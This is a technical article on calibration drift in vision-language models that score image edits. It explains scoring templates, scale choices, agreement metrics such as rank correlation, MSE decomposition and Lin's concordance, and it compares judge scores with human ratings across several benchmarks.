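# Calibration drift in vision-language models that judge image edits

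## How a vision-language model scores an edited image

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text. Since about 2023, researchers have used these models to judge images made by other models. They give the judge an image and a scoring scale, then read the score from its reply. These scores are used to rank image-editing systems on benchmarks, filter training data and provide rewards in reinforcement learning. A judge can rank two edits correctly even when both scores are too high, too low or too close together, so rankings can hide these errors. "Calibration drift" is one name for this problem, though researchers also use "drift" to describe a judge changing over time.

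In instruction-based image editing, a user supplies a source image and a written instruction, and the editing model returns an edited image. *GEditBench v2* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2026) gives the example of replacing a person's cotton shirt with a silk one. A good result has the texture and sheen of silk and keeps the person's identity, the background lighting and the geometry of the scene. An editor can therefore fail by changing too little, by changing too much, or by making the right changes but producing an image that looks fake.

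Older automatic metrics cover only part of this. PSNR and SSIM compare two images by pixels and small patches, and LPIPS compares them through the internal features of a neural network. All three measure how much changed, but not whether the user wanted the change. An editor that returned the cotton shirt untouched would get a perfect similarity score against the source. CLIP-Score measures how well an image matches a text, and it cannot detect over-editing. *VIEScore* (Ku, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared LPIPS with human ratings on text-guided editing. The rank correlation between LPIPS and overall human ratings (1 means the same order, 0 no relation) was 0.11, while human raters correlated with one another at 0.42. *ImgEdit* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2025) also describes CLIP-Score, PSNR and SSIM as poor matches for human judgment.

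Human ratings remain the reference, but they are slow and expensive to collect. In ImagenHub, the dataset of human ratings behind the VIEScore study, three people rated every image. Text-guided editing alone took 4,296 ratings (179 inputs, eight editing models and three raters), and each new editing model needs a new batch. The raters also disagreed a good deal, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.4, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Noise in the ratings limits how closely a judge can be expected to match them.

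### From prompt to number

A judging program sends the model a prompt containing the source image, the edited image, the editing instruction, the criteria, a scale with some explanation of what its numbers mean, and a required answer format. The model writes a short rationale and one or more numbers, which the program then extracts and combines. *EditScore* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same interface, with the instruction, input image and output image as inputs and reasoning and a score as outputs.

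The criteria are nearly always the same three, under varying names. Instruction following is whether the requested change was made. Preservation, which Jiang and colleagues call visual consistency, is whether everything else stayed the same. Visual quality is whether the image looks natural and free of artifacts.

Extracting the number was an obstacle for early judges. Ku and colleagues required the answer in JSON, a structured text format, and searched it with pattern matching. CogVLM often gave numbers outside the permitted range, and BLIP-2 tended to answer zero. Where extraction failed, Ku and colleagues filled in a random value, so that a judge that ignored the format would have a lower correlation. This is sensible if only the order of the scores matters, but it would distort any average computed from them.

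### The VIEScore template

Many later editing benchmarks adopted or adapted the template of VIEScore, which uses two prompts to score an edit. The semantic consistency prompt contains the original image, the edited image and the instruction, and the model returns two sub-scores from 0 to 10. The first measures editing success, where 0 means the edited image does not follow the instruction at all and 10 means it follows it perfectly. The second is labeled "degree of overediting", although higher scores mean less overediting. A 0 means the scene is completely different from the original, and a 10 means the edit is minimal yet effective.

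The perceptual quality prompt contains only the edited image. The model again returns two sub-scores from 0 to 10, one for naturalness and one for freedom from artifacts. Ku and colleagues left out the source image because extra images seemed to confuse the models. With GPT-4v as the judge, the correlation with human quality ratings on text-guided editing was 0.43 without the inputs and 0.23 with them.

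If α₁ and α₂ are the consistency sub-scores and β₁ and β₂ the quality sub-scores, the overall score is

O = √( min(α₁, α₂) × min(β₁, β₂) )

Suppose a judge gives the silk-shirt edit 9 for success, 6 for overediting because the background light shifted, 8 for naturalness and 7 for artifacts. The lower of the first two scores is 6 and the lower of the last two is 7, so the overall score is √(6 × 7), about 6.5. A zero on any sub-score makes the overall score zero. *SketchAssist* (2025), which applies the rule to sketch editing, explains that taking the minimum strictly penalizes any single failure.

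Other benchmarks use the same prompts but combine the scores differently. *SpatialFlow-GRPO* (2026) averages each pair of sub-scores, whereas VIEScore takes the smaller of the two. With the same four numbers, both averages are 7.5, and so is the overall score. The published score is a full point higher even though the edit and the judge's reply are the same, so a score means little without the rule used to calculate it.

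Ku and colleagues chose the 0 to 10 range for convenience. It is roughly as fine as the human scale in ImagenHub, where raters chose among 0, 0.5 and 1 for each aspect and the mean of three ratings can take seven values. To compare the two, they divided the judge's scores by ten. Their prompts describe only the endpoints of the range, so a judge's 6 has no defined meaning and need not correspond to a human 0.6.

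Their test compared rankings, so it did not check that tie either. GPT-4o reached a rank correlation of 0.38 with human overall ratings on text-guided editing, close to the 0.42 between humans. Ku and colleagues did notice that the scores of LLaVA, a small open model, tended to bunch at certain numbers.

### How later benchmarks changed the scale

*Step1X-Edit* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduced GEdit-Bench, which keeps VIEScore's criteria and its 0 to 10 range. The benchmark has 606 test cases in 11 categories, based on editing requests that people had posted online. Two judges scored the same edits: Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, and a closed OpenAI model, which appears as GPT-4.1 in the paper's tables but as GPT-4o in its text. The mean overall scores for the English instructions were as follows.

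| Editing model | GPT-4.1 as judge | Qwen2.5-VL-72B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| AnyEdit | 2.85 | 3.64 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 3.22 | 4.58 |
| MagicBrush | 4.19 | 5.56 |
| OmniGen | 5.01 | 6.35 |
| Step1X-Edit | 6.44 | 7.07 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 6.51 | 6.97 |
| Doubao | 6.98 | 7.23 |
| GPT-4o | 7.49 | 7.69 |

The two judges rank the editors in the same order, except that Step1X-Edit and Gemini trade places. Qwen's scores are higher for every editor, by more than 1.3 points for InstructPix2Pix, MagicBrush and OmniGen but by only 0.2 for GPT-4o, so subtracting a constant from them would not give the other judge's scores. The table doesn't show which judge is closer to human opinion.

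For GEdit-Bench, Liu and colleagues had 55 participants rate the output of four editors with five labels, from "worst" to "excellent", and converted the labels to 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The lowest score a participant can give an edit is therefore 2, while a vision-language judge can score it 0. This conversion could explain some of the difference between human and judge averages.

ImgEdit-Bench moved to a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-4o rates instruction adherence, editing quality and detail preservation, with a detailed scoring rubric for each type of edit. Ye and colleagues cap the quality and preservation scores at the adherence score, on the reasoning that a beautiful picture which ignores the instruction is not a good edit. An untouched cotton shirt that would earn 1 for adherence and 5 for each of the others ends up with three 1s. VIEScore's minimum has a similar purpose, but there a low score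 for overediting also pulls down a successful edit. Under ImgEdit's cap the influence runs only from adherence to the other two. (Ye and colleagues also trained a judge of their own, ImgEdit-Judge.)

Developers often report both benchmarks side by side. *VIBE* (2026), a paper on a new editor, reports 6.81 overall on GEdit-Bench and 4.42 for object removal on ImgEdit-Bench, both with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Rescaling ImgEdit-Bench's 1–5 range to GEdit-Bench's 0–10 would turn the 4.42 into about 8.6, but comparing the two scores would still be unsound because the benchmarks use different instructions, rubrics and rules for combining ratings. The field has not settled on either range. Luo and colleagues widened VIEScore's range to 0–25, and *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) adds three ratings into a total between 3 and 30.

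### Measuring agreement with people

The scoring described so far is pointwise, meaning the judge receives one edit and gives it a number. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two edits of the same image under the same instruction and picks the better one, without rating how good either is. Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) favor comparison over scoring. In *GenArena*, they run each pair twice, swapping the order of the images, and count a tie if the verdict changes.

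The usual reference is the human mean rating, the average of the numbers that several people gave to the same edit. Researchers check a judge against it in several ways:

- **Rank correlation** measures agreement in order only. Spearman's version correlates the ranks of the edits. Kendall's, in its simplest form, takes the share of pairs that judge and humans order the same way and subtracts the share they order oppositely. Both run from −1 to 1, and neither changes if someone stretches, squeezes or shifts the judge's scale without altering the order.
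- **Pairwise accuracy** is the share of human-ranked pairs in which the judge prefers the edit that humans prefer. A pointwise judge can take this test too. Luo and colleagues count a pair as correct when the edit that humans preferred gets the higher score, and leave out pairs that the human annotators ranked as equal.
- **Mean absolute error** is the average distance between the judge's score and the human mean, ignoring sign. With judge scores jᵢ and human means hᵢ for n edits, it is (1/n) Σ |jᵢ − hᵢ|. The result is in points of the scale, so both sets of numbers have to be on the same scale first.

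Suppose people rate two attempts at the silk shirt on a scale of 0 to 10, giving the first a mean of 3 and the second a mean of 5, and a judge gives them 7 and 8. The judge ranks the edits correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 100% and its rank correlation is 1. But its mean absolute error is (4 + 3) / 2 = 3.5 points. It inflates both scores and shrinks the gap between them from two points to one. This judge works well for choosing the better edit, but using it to filter training data with a cutoff of 6 would keep both edits, even though people rated both below 6.

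A judge can compare edits correctly and still give them scores that are far off, partly because of how the prompts are written. A prompt that asks for a rating from 0 to 10 but describes only the two ends leaves the judge to decide what the scores in between mean.

### Two senses of "calibration drift"

Li and colleagues adopt pairwise comparison to reduce the "calibration drift and inconsistency inherent in absolute pointwise scoring". They don't define calibration drift, but their argument suggests that they mean a judge has trouble applying a constant standard when it scores edits one at a time, so a single judge's scores can vary even though the model hasn't changed.

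Elsewhere, drift means change over time, and the common terms are "judge drift" and "version drift". *Who Drifted* (2026) deals with judges that companies run as online services, where a silent update can alter the scoring. When scores drop, either the system under test or the judge may have changed. The paper proposes keeping a fixed set of human-labeled items and rescoring it periodically. Because the items stay the same, a shift in their scores points to the judge. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" more broadly, for a fixed judge that agrees less with people because the cases it receives have changed.

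The measured examples come from text, and some are large. In a study of automated peer review, *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus rated the same 24 papers under a prompt stating that about 30% of submissions are accepted. Opus 4.6 rated 92% of the papers acceptable, while Opus 5.5 rated 12% acceptable. Changing the prompt moved any one model's share by at most 25 percentage points, but the gap between versions ranged from 43 to 79 points.

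Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, scored machine-learning research proposals with successive versions of three open models. They distinguish three kinds of change between versions: a shift of the whole scale, a change in ranking and a loss of resolution. From Qwen 3.5 to 3.6, the scale mostly shifted toward leniency. Mistral Small 3.2 lost resolution, giving 93% of 300 proposals the same score, although its written rationales remained specific to each one. In image editing, researchers have so far warned about such changes more than they have measured them. Jiang and colleagues note that scores from closed judges may become unstable as companies update the models.

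Calibration drift, defined broadly enough to cover both senses, is any departure of a judge's use of the scale from the reference scale, whether the departure is constant or varies with the prompt, the sample, the session or the version of the judge. A judge that has always scored three points too high will look steady until someone compares its scores with human ratings, whereas scoring the same edits again is enough to reveal a change between versions.

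## Correct order and correct level are different properties

Suppose people give four edits mean ratings of 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a scale of 0 to 10, and a judge scores the same edits 7, 7.5, 8 and 8.5. The judge has the order right, so its rank correlation is 1 and its pairwise accuracy is 100%. But its scores are 2.75 points too high on average, and they rise by only half a point for every two-point rise in the human ratings. With a pass mark of 7, the judge would pass all four edits, while people would pass only the last.

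### Why rank measures miss a wrong scale

The judge's scores in this example follow the rule judge = 6.5 + 0.25 × human, so a higher human rating always gives a higher judge score.

Applying a strictly increasing function to a judge's scores preserves the order of every pair of edits, including ties. Spearman's correlation, Kendall's correlation and pairwise accuracy therefore stay the same. A judge that reproduced the human means perfectly would get the same results on these measures as the judge in the example.

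Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, is also 1 here, because it ignores shifts and positive rescaling. Evaluations often rely on these measures. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of language models that grade medical text, found a median correlation of 0.69 across 13 studies that reported a Pearson or Spearman correlation with experts. The review recommends interpreting correlation separately from agreement.

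A judge's scores can correlate with human scores and still be far too high or too low on average. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested language models as judges of essays from ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which are scored from 0 to 1000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest averaged 189 points below. According to the paper, a judge with a correlation of 0.52 could be either lenient or harsh.

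### Splitting the error into three parts

Mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between judge and human scores, depends on the level. It can also show what kind of error a judge makes. Here, μ is a mean, σ is a standard deviation (computed by dividing by the number of edits) and ρ is Pearson's correlation.

The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance. Applied to the difference between judge and human scores, this gives

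MSE = (μ_judge − μ_human)² + variance of (judge − human)

The variance of a difference is

σ_judge² + σ_human² − 2ρσ_judge σ_human

Adding and subtracting ρ²σ_human² completes the square:

MSE = (μ_judge − μ_human)² + (σ_judge − ρσ_human)² + (1 − ρ²)σ_human²

Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, derived an equivalent split into mean, slope and residual components. They pictured correcting a forecast as shifting a line on a graph to remove the average error, then rotating it to bring the slope to one.

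A shift removes only the squared offset, which in the example is 2.75², or 7.5625. Subtracting 2.75 from every score would eliminate it without changing the gaps between edits.

The spread term measures how far the judge's spread is from the spread that would best predict human ratings. In the example, the standard deviation is about 2.236 for the human ratings and 0.559 for the judge's. With ρ = 1, the term is (0.559 − 2.236)², or 2.8125.

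The remainder is the error that no shift or stretch can remove. Here it is zero, because the judge's scores lie on a straight line plotted against the human ratings. The total is 7.5625 + 2.8125 + 0 = 10.375, which matches a direct calculation from the four errors of 5, 3.5, 2 and 0.5. Recalibration means fitting a rule to human-rated examples, and in this case the rule human = 4 × judge − 26 would remove all of the error.

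The spread term contains ρσ_human rather than σ_human because an imperfect judge makes smaller errors if its scores stay closer to the average. If the human standard deviation is 2 and the correlation is 0.5, the best standard deviation for the judge is 1. A judge that spreads its scores as widely as people do would have a spread term of 1. So a judge can cover a narrower range than people do (compression) without any spread error.

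*Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026) uses a different split, with (σ_judge − σ_human)² as the spread term and 2σ_judge σ_human(1 − ρ) as the remainder. If the judge and human raters both have a standard deviation of 2, correlate at 0.5, and have no offset between them, the squared error is 4 points under either split. The Mincer–Zarnowitz split puts 1 point in the spread term and 3 in the remainder, while the paper's split puts all 4 in the remainder. The Mincer–Zarnowitz split suits someone who wants to predict the human rating of each edit. The paper's split is better for someone who wants the judge's scores to have the same spread as human scores, for instance to estimate what share of edits would reach a pass mark.

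Both splits are limited because they use straight lines. If the judge had scored the four edits 5, 8, 8.5 and 9, the order would still be perfect and a curved rule could recover every human rating exactly, but Pearson's correlation would fall to 0.90 and the remainder would be 0.97. Murphy's decomposition, which meteorologists have long used, handles curves. As *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) sets out, expected error equals uncertainty (how much the outcomes vary) minus discrimination (how much of that variation the predictions capture) plus miscalibration. For squared error, miscalibration is zero only if every prediction equals the average outcome that goes with it, a condition that *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) states for weather forecasts. For a judge, this means that the edits it scores 7 should have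 an average human rating of 7. A straight-line check can miss failures of this kind because, as *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) points out, a forecast may pass the linear version of the test even though a curved correction would still improve it.

### Lin's concordance coefficient

Lin's concordance coefficient combines correlation and level in one number, with 1 for perfect agreement:

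ρ_c = 2ρσ_judge σ_human / (σ_judge² + σ_human² + (μ_judge − μ_human)²)

In the example, the concordance correlation coefficient is 2.5 / 12.875, or about 0.19. *A robust permutation test for the concordance correlation coefficient* expresses the coefficient as Pearson's correlation multiplied by an accuracy factor, which falls as the scores move away from the line where judge and human agree. The correlation in the example is 1, so the accuracy factor accounts for the whole loss. Removing only the offset would raise the coefficient to 0.47. Keeping the offset but giving the judge's scores the same spread as the human scores would raise it to 0.57.

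A judge can be better than another on squared error but worse on concordance. A judge that gives every edit a 5 has a mean squared error of 5, less than half that of the example judge, but its concordance is 0 because its scores don't depend on the edits. *The Many-to-Many Mapping* (2019) derives how much concordance can vary at a given mean squared error. When that error equals the variance of the human scores, as it does for this constant judge, concordance can be anywhere from 0 to 0.8.

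The intraclass correlation for absolute agreement is closely related and is also sensitive to differences in level. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) calculates it for language-model judges from a two-column table of mean human scores and model scores. Both coefficients tend to be higher when the items differ more in quality, so a judge may look better on a test set that mixes terrible and excellent edits than on one where all the edits are decent.

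### Kinds of miscalibration

The following invented judges all score the edits that people rated 2, 4, 6 and 8.

| Error | Judge scores | Squared offset | Spread term | Remainder | Mean squared error | Lin's concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset only | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.71 |
| Compression only | 4.25, 4.75, 5.25, 5.75 | 0 | 2.81 | 0 | 2.81 | 0.47 |
| Offset and compression | 7, 7.5, 8, 8.5 | 7.56 | 2.81 | 0 | 10.38 | 0.19 |
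| Exaggerated gaps | 0.5, 3.5, 6.5, 9.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.92 |
| Ceiling effect | 6, 8, 10, 10 | 12.25 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 13 | 0.35 |
| Ties from rounding | 7, 8, 8, 9 | 9 | 2 | 0.5 | 11.5 | 0.21 |

A judge can have an offset of zero and still give wrong scores. The judge that has only compression overrates the worst edit by 2.25 points and underrates the best by the same amount, and these errors cancel in the average. The judges in *LLM Judges as Raters* showed a similar pattern on the ENEM essays, though their errors didn't cancel. They averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 below for the strongest.

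Part of that pattern is regression to the mean. Human scores contain some luck, and the essays with the highest scores tend to have had good luck with their graders. Even a judge that measured quality perfectly would on average score these essays lower than the graders did, so the paper treats its figures as upper bounds.

A ceiling effect destroys information. The judge in the table adds four points to every edit, but its scale stops at 10, so the edits that people rated 6 and 8 are tied. No later correction can separate them using the scores alone. Rounding can have the same effect. The last row shows the original example judge restricted to whole numbers, with the two middle edits now tied. This judge's score moves only a quarter of a point for each human point, so human ratings must differ by four points to move it by one. The ties in these two rows lower Spearman's correlation only from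 1 to 0.95.

Human scores can also cluster near the top of the scale when many items are good. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a language-model judge and 16 human experts rated business advice from 1 to 5, and both gave scores near the maximum on part of the rubric. When scores vary this little, rank correlation may be low even if the judge's level is about right.

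A judge can also exaggerate gaps rather than compress them, as one did in a study of computer code. A decompiler turns a finished program back into code that people can read, though usually with difficulty. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, Asjad (2026) had one language model tidy up such code and another judge its readability from 1 to 5. A human volunteer who didn't know the hypotheses rated 20 pairs of raw and tidied functions. On overall usefulness, the volunteer's averages were 3.00 for the raw code and 4.25 for the tidied code, a gap of 1.25. The judge's averages were 1.30 and 4.75, a gap of 3.45, or 2.8 times as large.

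The rank correlation was 0.77, and both the volunteer and the judge preferred the tidied version in nearly every pair. Averaged over all the code, the judge's ratings were only 0.6 points below the volunteer's, but the judge rated the raw code 1.7 points lower than the volunteer did and the tidied code half a point higher. The judge's ratings therefore show an improvement from tidying about 2.2 points larger than the volunteer's ratings do.

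The human ratings in this comparison are weak evidence, however. The volunteer had no experience in reverse engineering and, when rating four pairs a second time, gave the same rating only a quarter of the time. Asjad therefore places no weight on individual ratings, but notes that the judge's gap was larger than the volunteer's in 17 of the 20 pairs and on all four parts of the rubric. The judge may still have been right about the raw code and the volunteer too generous.

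### Correct level, wrong order

The reverse failure also occurs. Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, asked vision-language models to rate how easily a word calls up a mental image, on a scale of 1 to 7. The models rated each word both without a picture and alongside various pictures, including random noise. The reference was a published set of human ratings. For InternVL3, an open model, the results on the 1,023 words with human ratings below 4 were:

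| InternVL3, words that are hard to picture | No picture | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Average error (judge minus human) | +1.48 | −0.05 |
| Root mean squared error | 1.59 | 0.74 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.46 | −0.04 |

Adding noise removed the inflation and cut the typical error by more than half, but it also reduced the accuracy of the ordering to chance. Someone who looked only at the error would conclude that the noise had improved the judge.

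InternVL3's scores were at about the right level partly because of which words were in the group. With the noise picture, it also rated the easily pictured words low, on average 2.64 points below people. A judge that gives low scores to everything will be about right on items that deserve low scores. An image-editing judge tested only on bad edits could pass for the same reason.

A model's ordering can also improve over a full set of items while its level gets worse. When Qwen2.5-VL was given a photograph matched to each word, its rank correlation over all the words rose from 0.36 to 0.58, but its ratings became more lenient, and its average error grew from +0.39 to +1.33.

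### When the offset is not shared

An offset leaves a ranking intact only if it applies equally to everything in the ranking. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for language models, relies on this condition. It uses a panel of three judges to score every model and argues that the panel's constant offset therefore can't affect the rankings. That is correct for a constant offset, but using the same judges for every model doesn't guarantee that the offset is constant, since they may score some models more leniently than others.

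Compression doesn't change the order of edits by itself, but it allows a smaller bias to reverse them. If people rate edit B above edit A by d points, and the judge's scores rise by s points for each human point, the judge will reverse the pair when it gives A a bonus of more than s × d. Without compression, s is 1, so reversing a two-point human gap takes a bonus of more than two points. In the running example, s is 0.25, so it takes more than half a point. If the judge adds 0.6 points for one editing model's style, an edit that people rated 4 rises from 7.5 to 8.1 and overtakes one that people rated 6, which gets 8.

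It also matters whether the offset varies with the instruction or with the editing model. Suppose two editors each carry out two instructions. On the first, people rate editor A's result 5 and editor B's 7, and the judge gives the same scores. On the second, people give 3 and 4, but the judge scores both results five points too high, at 8 and 9. B still scores higher on both instructions, and its average lead is 1.5 points whether people or the judge do the scoring. A leaderboard would be unaffected, provided every editor attempts every instruction. But the judge scores both results from the second instruction above both from the first, so all four comparisons across instructions are wrong. Using these scores to filter training data that mixes instructions would keep the wrong edits.

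An offset that varies with the system under test does damage the leaderboard. The clearest evidence comes from machine translation, where von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, examined XCOMET, a trained metric that scores translations. XCOMET correlated best with human judgments in a 2023 competition between metrics. The human scores were error penalties, so values nearer zero are better. For Chinese-to-English translation, an XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human score of −5.2 for Lan-BridgeMT, the system that people rated best, and −10.2 for NLLB-Greedy, the system they rated worst.

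Von Däniken and colleagues used data from all 15 systems to fit one increasing curve from XCOMET scores to human scores, then compared the curve's estimate of each system's average human score with the actual average. The estimate was 0.8 points too low for Lan-BridgeMT and 2.0 points too high for NLLB-Greedy. When the systems were ranked by average XCOMET score instead, a GPT-4 system replaced Lan-BridgeMT in first place, and NLLB-Greedy rose from 15th to 12th. ONLINE-A fell from sixth to eighth, even though the curve estimated its average almost exactly, because XCOMET's scores for two other systems were too high.

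The paper's condition is that the conversion between metric and human scores is increasing and the same for every system. This doesn't guarantee that average scores stay in order unless the conversion is also a straight line. Suppose again that a judge scores edits 5, 8, 8.5 and 9 when people rate them 2, 4, 6 and 8. One editor produces two edits that people rate 4 each, and another produces one rated 2 and one rated 8. The human averages are 4 and 5, but the judge's averages are 8 and 7. The judge orders every pair of edits correctly and applies the same standard to both editors, yet it ranks the wrong editor first.

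There is weak evidence of the same problem in image editing, where the two judges on GEdit-Bench disagreed about whether Step1X-Edit or Gemini 2 Flash was better. No single linear rescaling of the scores could reverse the order of two averages. But the two editors were within 0.1 points of each other under both judges, so the reversal could be noise.

### Calibration of scores and of confidence

In machine learning, "calibration" more often refers to probabilities. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) defines it through the true chance that a label applies, given the probability that a classifier predicted. When a well-calibrated classifier predicts 80%, the label applies 80% of the time. A judge that compares pairs of edits could meet this standard without ever scoring an edit, by agreeing with people in 80% of the comparisons where it is 80% confident. A judge whose scores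 match the human mean on every edit could still report far too little confidence in them.

The two ideas have the same mathematical form, since both require a prediction to equal the average outcome that goes with it. For confidence the outcome is whether the judge was right, and for score calibration it is the human rating. Evidence that a judge knows when it is likely to be wrong therefore doesn't show that its scores are at the right level. ("Resolution" is another word with two uses. In work on probability forecasts it means how well the forecasts separate different outcomes. For a judge's scores it means the smallest difference in quality that they can register.)

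### Whose level counts as correct?

An offset is measured against human ratings, and people don't all use a scale in the same way, though the differences are sometimes small. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated text written by language models, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.97. Their absolute agreement, calculated for the average of all nine, was 0.996. A judge's offset from such a panel is well defined. But among the 16 experts who rated business advice, the average rank correlation between two people was only 0.16, and ImagenHub's raters were also far from unanimous.

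The word-rating study shows how much a new group of people can differ from an established reference. Fifty participants rated 500 of the words again. When the accompanying picture was blank, their averages had a root mean squared error of 1.15 against the published human ratings, compared with 1.20 for InternVL3 under the same conditions. The new participants rated the words that are hard to picture 0.73 points higher than the published ratings, and the easily pictured words 0.21 points lower. Against the published scale, even these human ratings would count as inflated and compressed, although regression to the mean probably accounts for some of this.

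The true level is therefore partly a convention, because it depends on who rated the edits and on choices such as counting GEdit-Bench's lowest label as 2. If the same people rate every edit, a strict rater at least doesn't lower the scores of only some edits. Another common fix is to standardize each rater's scores to the same mean and spread. This removes differences between raters, but it also removes the level, so the results can't be used to measure an offset.

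If one judge averages 4.5 on a set of edits and another averages 6, the second is 1.5 points more lenient regardless of who the human raters are. But which judge is better calibrated depends on the raters. The first judge's average is closer if the raters average 5, and the second's is closer if they average 6.

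## What comparisons with human ratings show

In several studies from 2026, people and vision-language judges scored the same kinds of edits. Some judges scored too high and others too low. The judges were much better at ranking editing models than at ranking individual edits.

### One judge for editing and generation

*ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026) compared human and automatic ratings of 6,469 images from 14 models. Half of the tasks were to generate a new image, and half were to edit an existing one. Three people rated each image from 1 to 5 on prompt relevance, aesthetic quality, content coherence and freedom from artifacts. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each image once, using the same criteria and the same descriptions of the five levels. The table gives the results rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Offsets are the judge's rating minus the human rating.

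| Criterion | Rank correlation, one rater with two others | Rank correlation, judge with two raters | Kendall accuracy of judge | Offset, all images | Offset, generation | Offset, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt relevance | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.79 | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.76 | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.06 |
| Content coherence | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.74 | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.07 |
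| Artifacts | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.75 | +0.06 | +0.07 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.78 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

Kendall accuracy is another name for pairwise accuracy, so guessing would give about 0.5. On every criterion except artifacts, the judge predicted the average of two raters better than a third rater did.

On the original 1–5 scale, the judge was 0.27 points too harsh on prompt relevance and 0.22 points too lenient on artifacts. These offsets partly cancelled out, leaving it only 0.08 points too harsh overall. According to Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues, it penalized flaws such as unreadable text and misaligned layouts less than people did.

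The last two columns of the table are averages of the paper's separate results for each model and task, 20 for generation and 16 for editing. For generated images, the judge's overall mean was above the human mean in ten cases, below it in nine and equal to it in one. For edits, it was below the human mean in 15 cases and equal to it in one. The judge was also less lenient towards artifacts in edits than in generated images, and harsher on aesthetic quality and coherence.

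For the four models that can do all six types of task, people rated edits about 0.10 lower than generated images on the 0 to 1 scale, while the judge rated edits about 0.15 lower. Someone who used only the judge's scores would overestimate by about 50% how much worse these models are at editing than at generating images.

Errors on single images were much larger than the 0.08-point offset. The overall difference between the judge's score and the human mean had a standard deviation of 0.85 points on the 1–5 scale. The squared offset is therefore less than 1% of the mean squared error, so adding 0.08 points to every score would barely reduce that error.

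The judge's scores showed no sign of compression. For every model and task, they varied more than the human averages did. Some of this extra variation is expected, because averaging three people's ratings smooths out their individual quirks, while the judge gave only one rating.

### A judge that scored most edits too high

*Human-Aligned MLLM Judges for Fine-Grained Image Editing Evaluation* (Liu, Weingord and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of inflation. The researchers had OpenAI's gpt-image-1 carry out edits using 100 photos and instructions from the HumanEdit dataset. Five people rated each edit on 12 factors, such as whether objects kept their identity and whether the lighting matched. Both they and the judge, GPT-5-mini, used a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

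Human ratings averaged 5.47 across the 12 factors and six types of edit, and the judge's averaged 6.19. The judge's mean was higher in 67 of the 72 combinations of factor and edit type.

| Type of edit | Number of edits | Human mean | Judge mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove an object | 34 | 5.99 | 6.12 | +0.13 |
| Replace an object | 18 | 5.61 | 6.44 | +0.83 |
| Change how objects relate | 6 | 5.56 | 6.15 | +0.60 |
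| Add an object | 9 | 5.50 | 6.43 | +0.93 |
| Change an action | 23 | 5.48 | 6.32 | +0.84 |
| Change the number of objects | 10 | 4.67 | 5.65 | +0.98 |

The offset differed by edit type, so the judge ranked the types in a different order than people did. People rated removals highest of the six types, while the judge ranked them fifth. Both ranked changes in the number of objects last. Some types have very few edits, but removal has the most.

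The inflation also varied by factor. It was greatest for identity preservation (1.19 points), plausibility (1.17) and alignment with the instruction (1.09), and least for seamlessness (0.18) and texture (0.29). When the instruction was to change the number of objects, people rated identity preservation 4.23 on average, and the judge rated it 6.40.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the judge aligns closely with people, and some of their results appear to support this. The judge's rating was within one point of the human mean 79% of the time. But most of the human averages lie between 5 and 6, so a judge could often get within a point without telling good edits from bad ones.

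On individual edits, the judge's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with human ratings across all factors, and the correlation was slightly negative for texture. Liu and colleagues also tested pairs of edits that people had rated more than two points apart, which should be easy to order. The judge agreed with people on 44% of them, while guessing would get 50%. Ties may explain part of this result. They say that such tests typically leave out tied pairs, but if this one counted them as errors, a judge that gives mostly 6s and 7s would get many pairs wrong.

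The mean squared error of these scores was 1.75, and subtracting the average offset from every score would remove only about a fifth of it. The judge's mean squared error was 2.79 when it rated whether the rest of the image stayed unchanged. The published means and standard deviations suggest that giving every edit the average human rating would have produced an error of about 1.3.

### Judges that disagree about the level

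Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *GRADE*, tested edits that need academic knowledge, such as drawing the product of a chemical reaction or correcting a geometric diagram. The judge sees a correct version of the image and answers a list of weighted yes-or-no questions about the reasoning behind the edit. It also rates visual consistency and readability as 0, 1 or 2. Five experts rated the output of three editing models on 68 samples under the same rules. The mean absolute errors, on a scale of 0 to 1, were:

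| Judge | Reasoning | Consistency | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.119 | 0.095 | 0.084 |
| GPT-5 | 0.152 | 0.168 | 0.122 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.180 | 0.123 | 0.084 |

Gemini 3 Flash was closest to the experts, although Qwen tied with it on readability. GPT-5 was closer than Qwen on reasoning but further away on the other two criteria.

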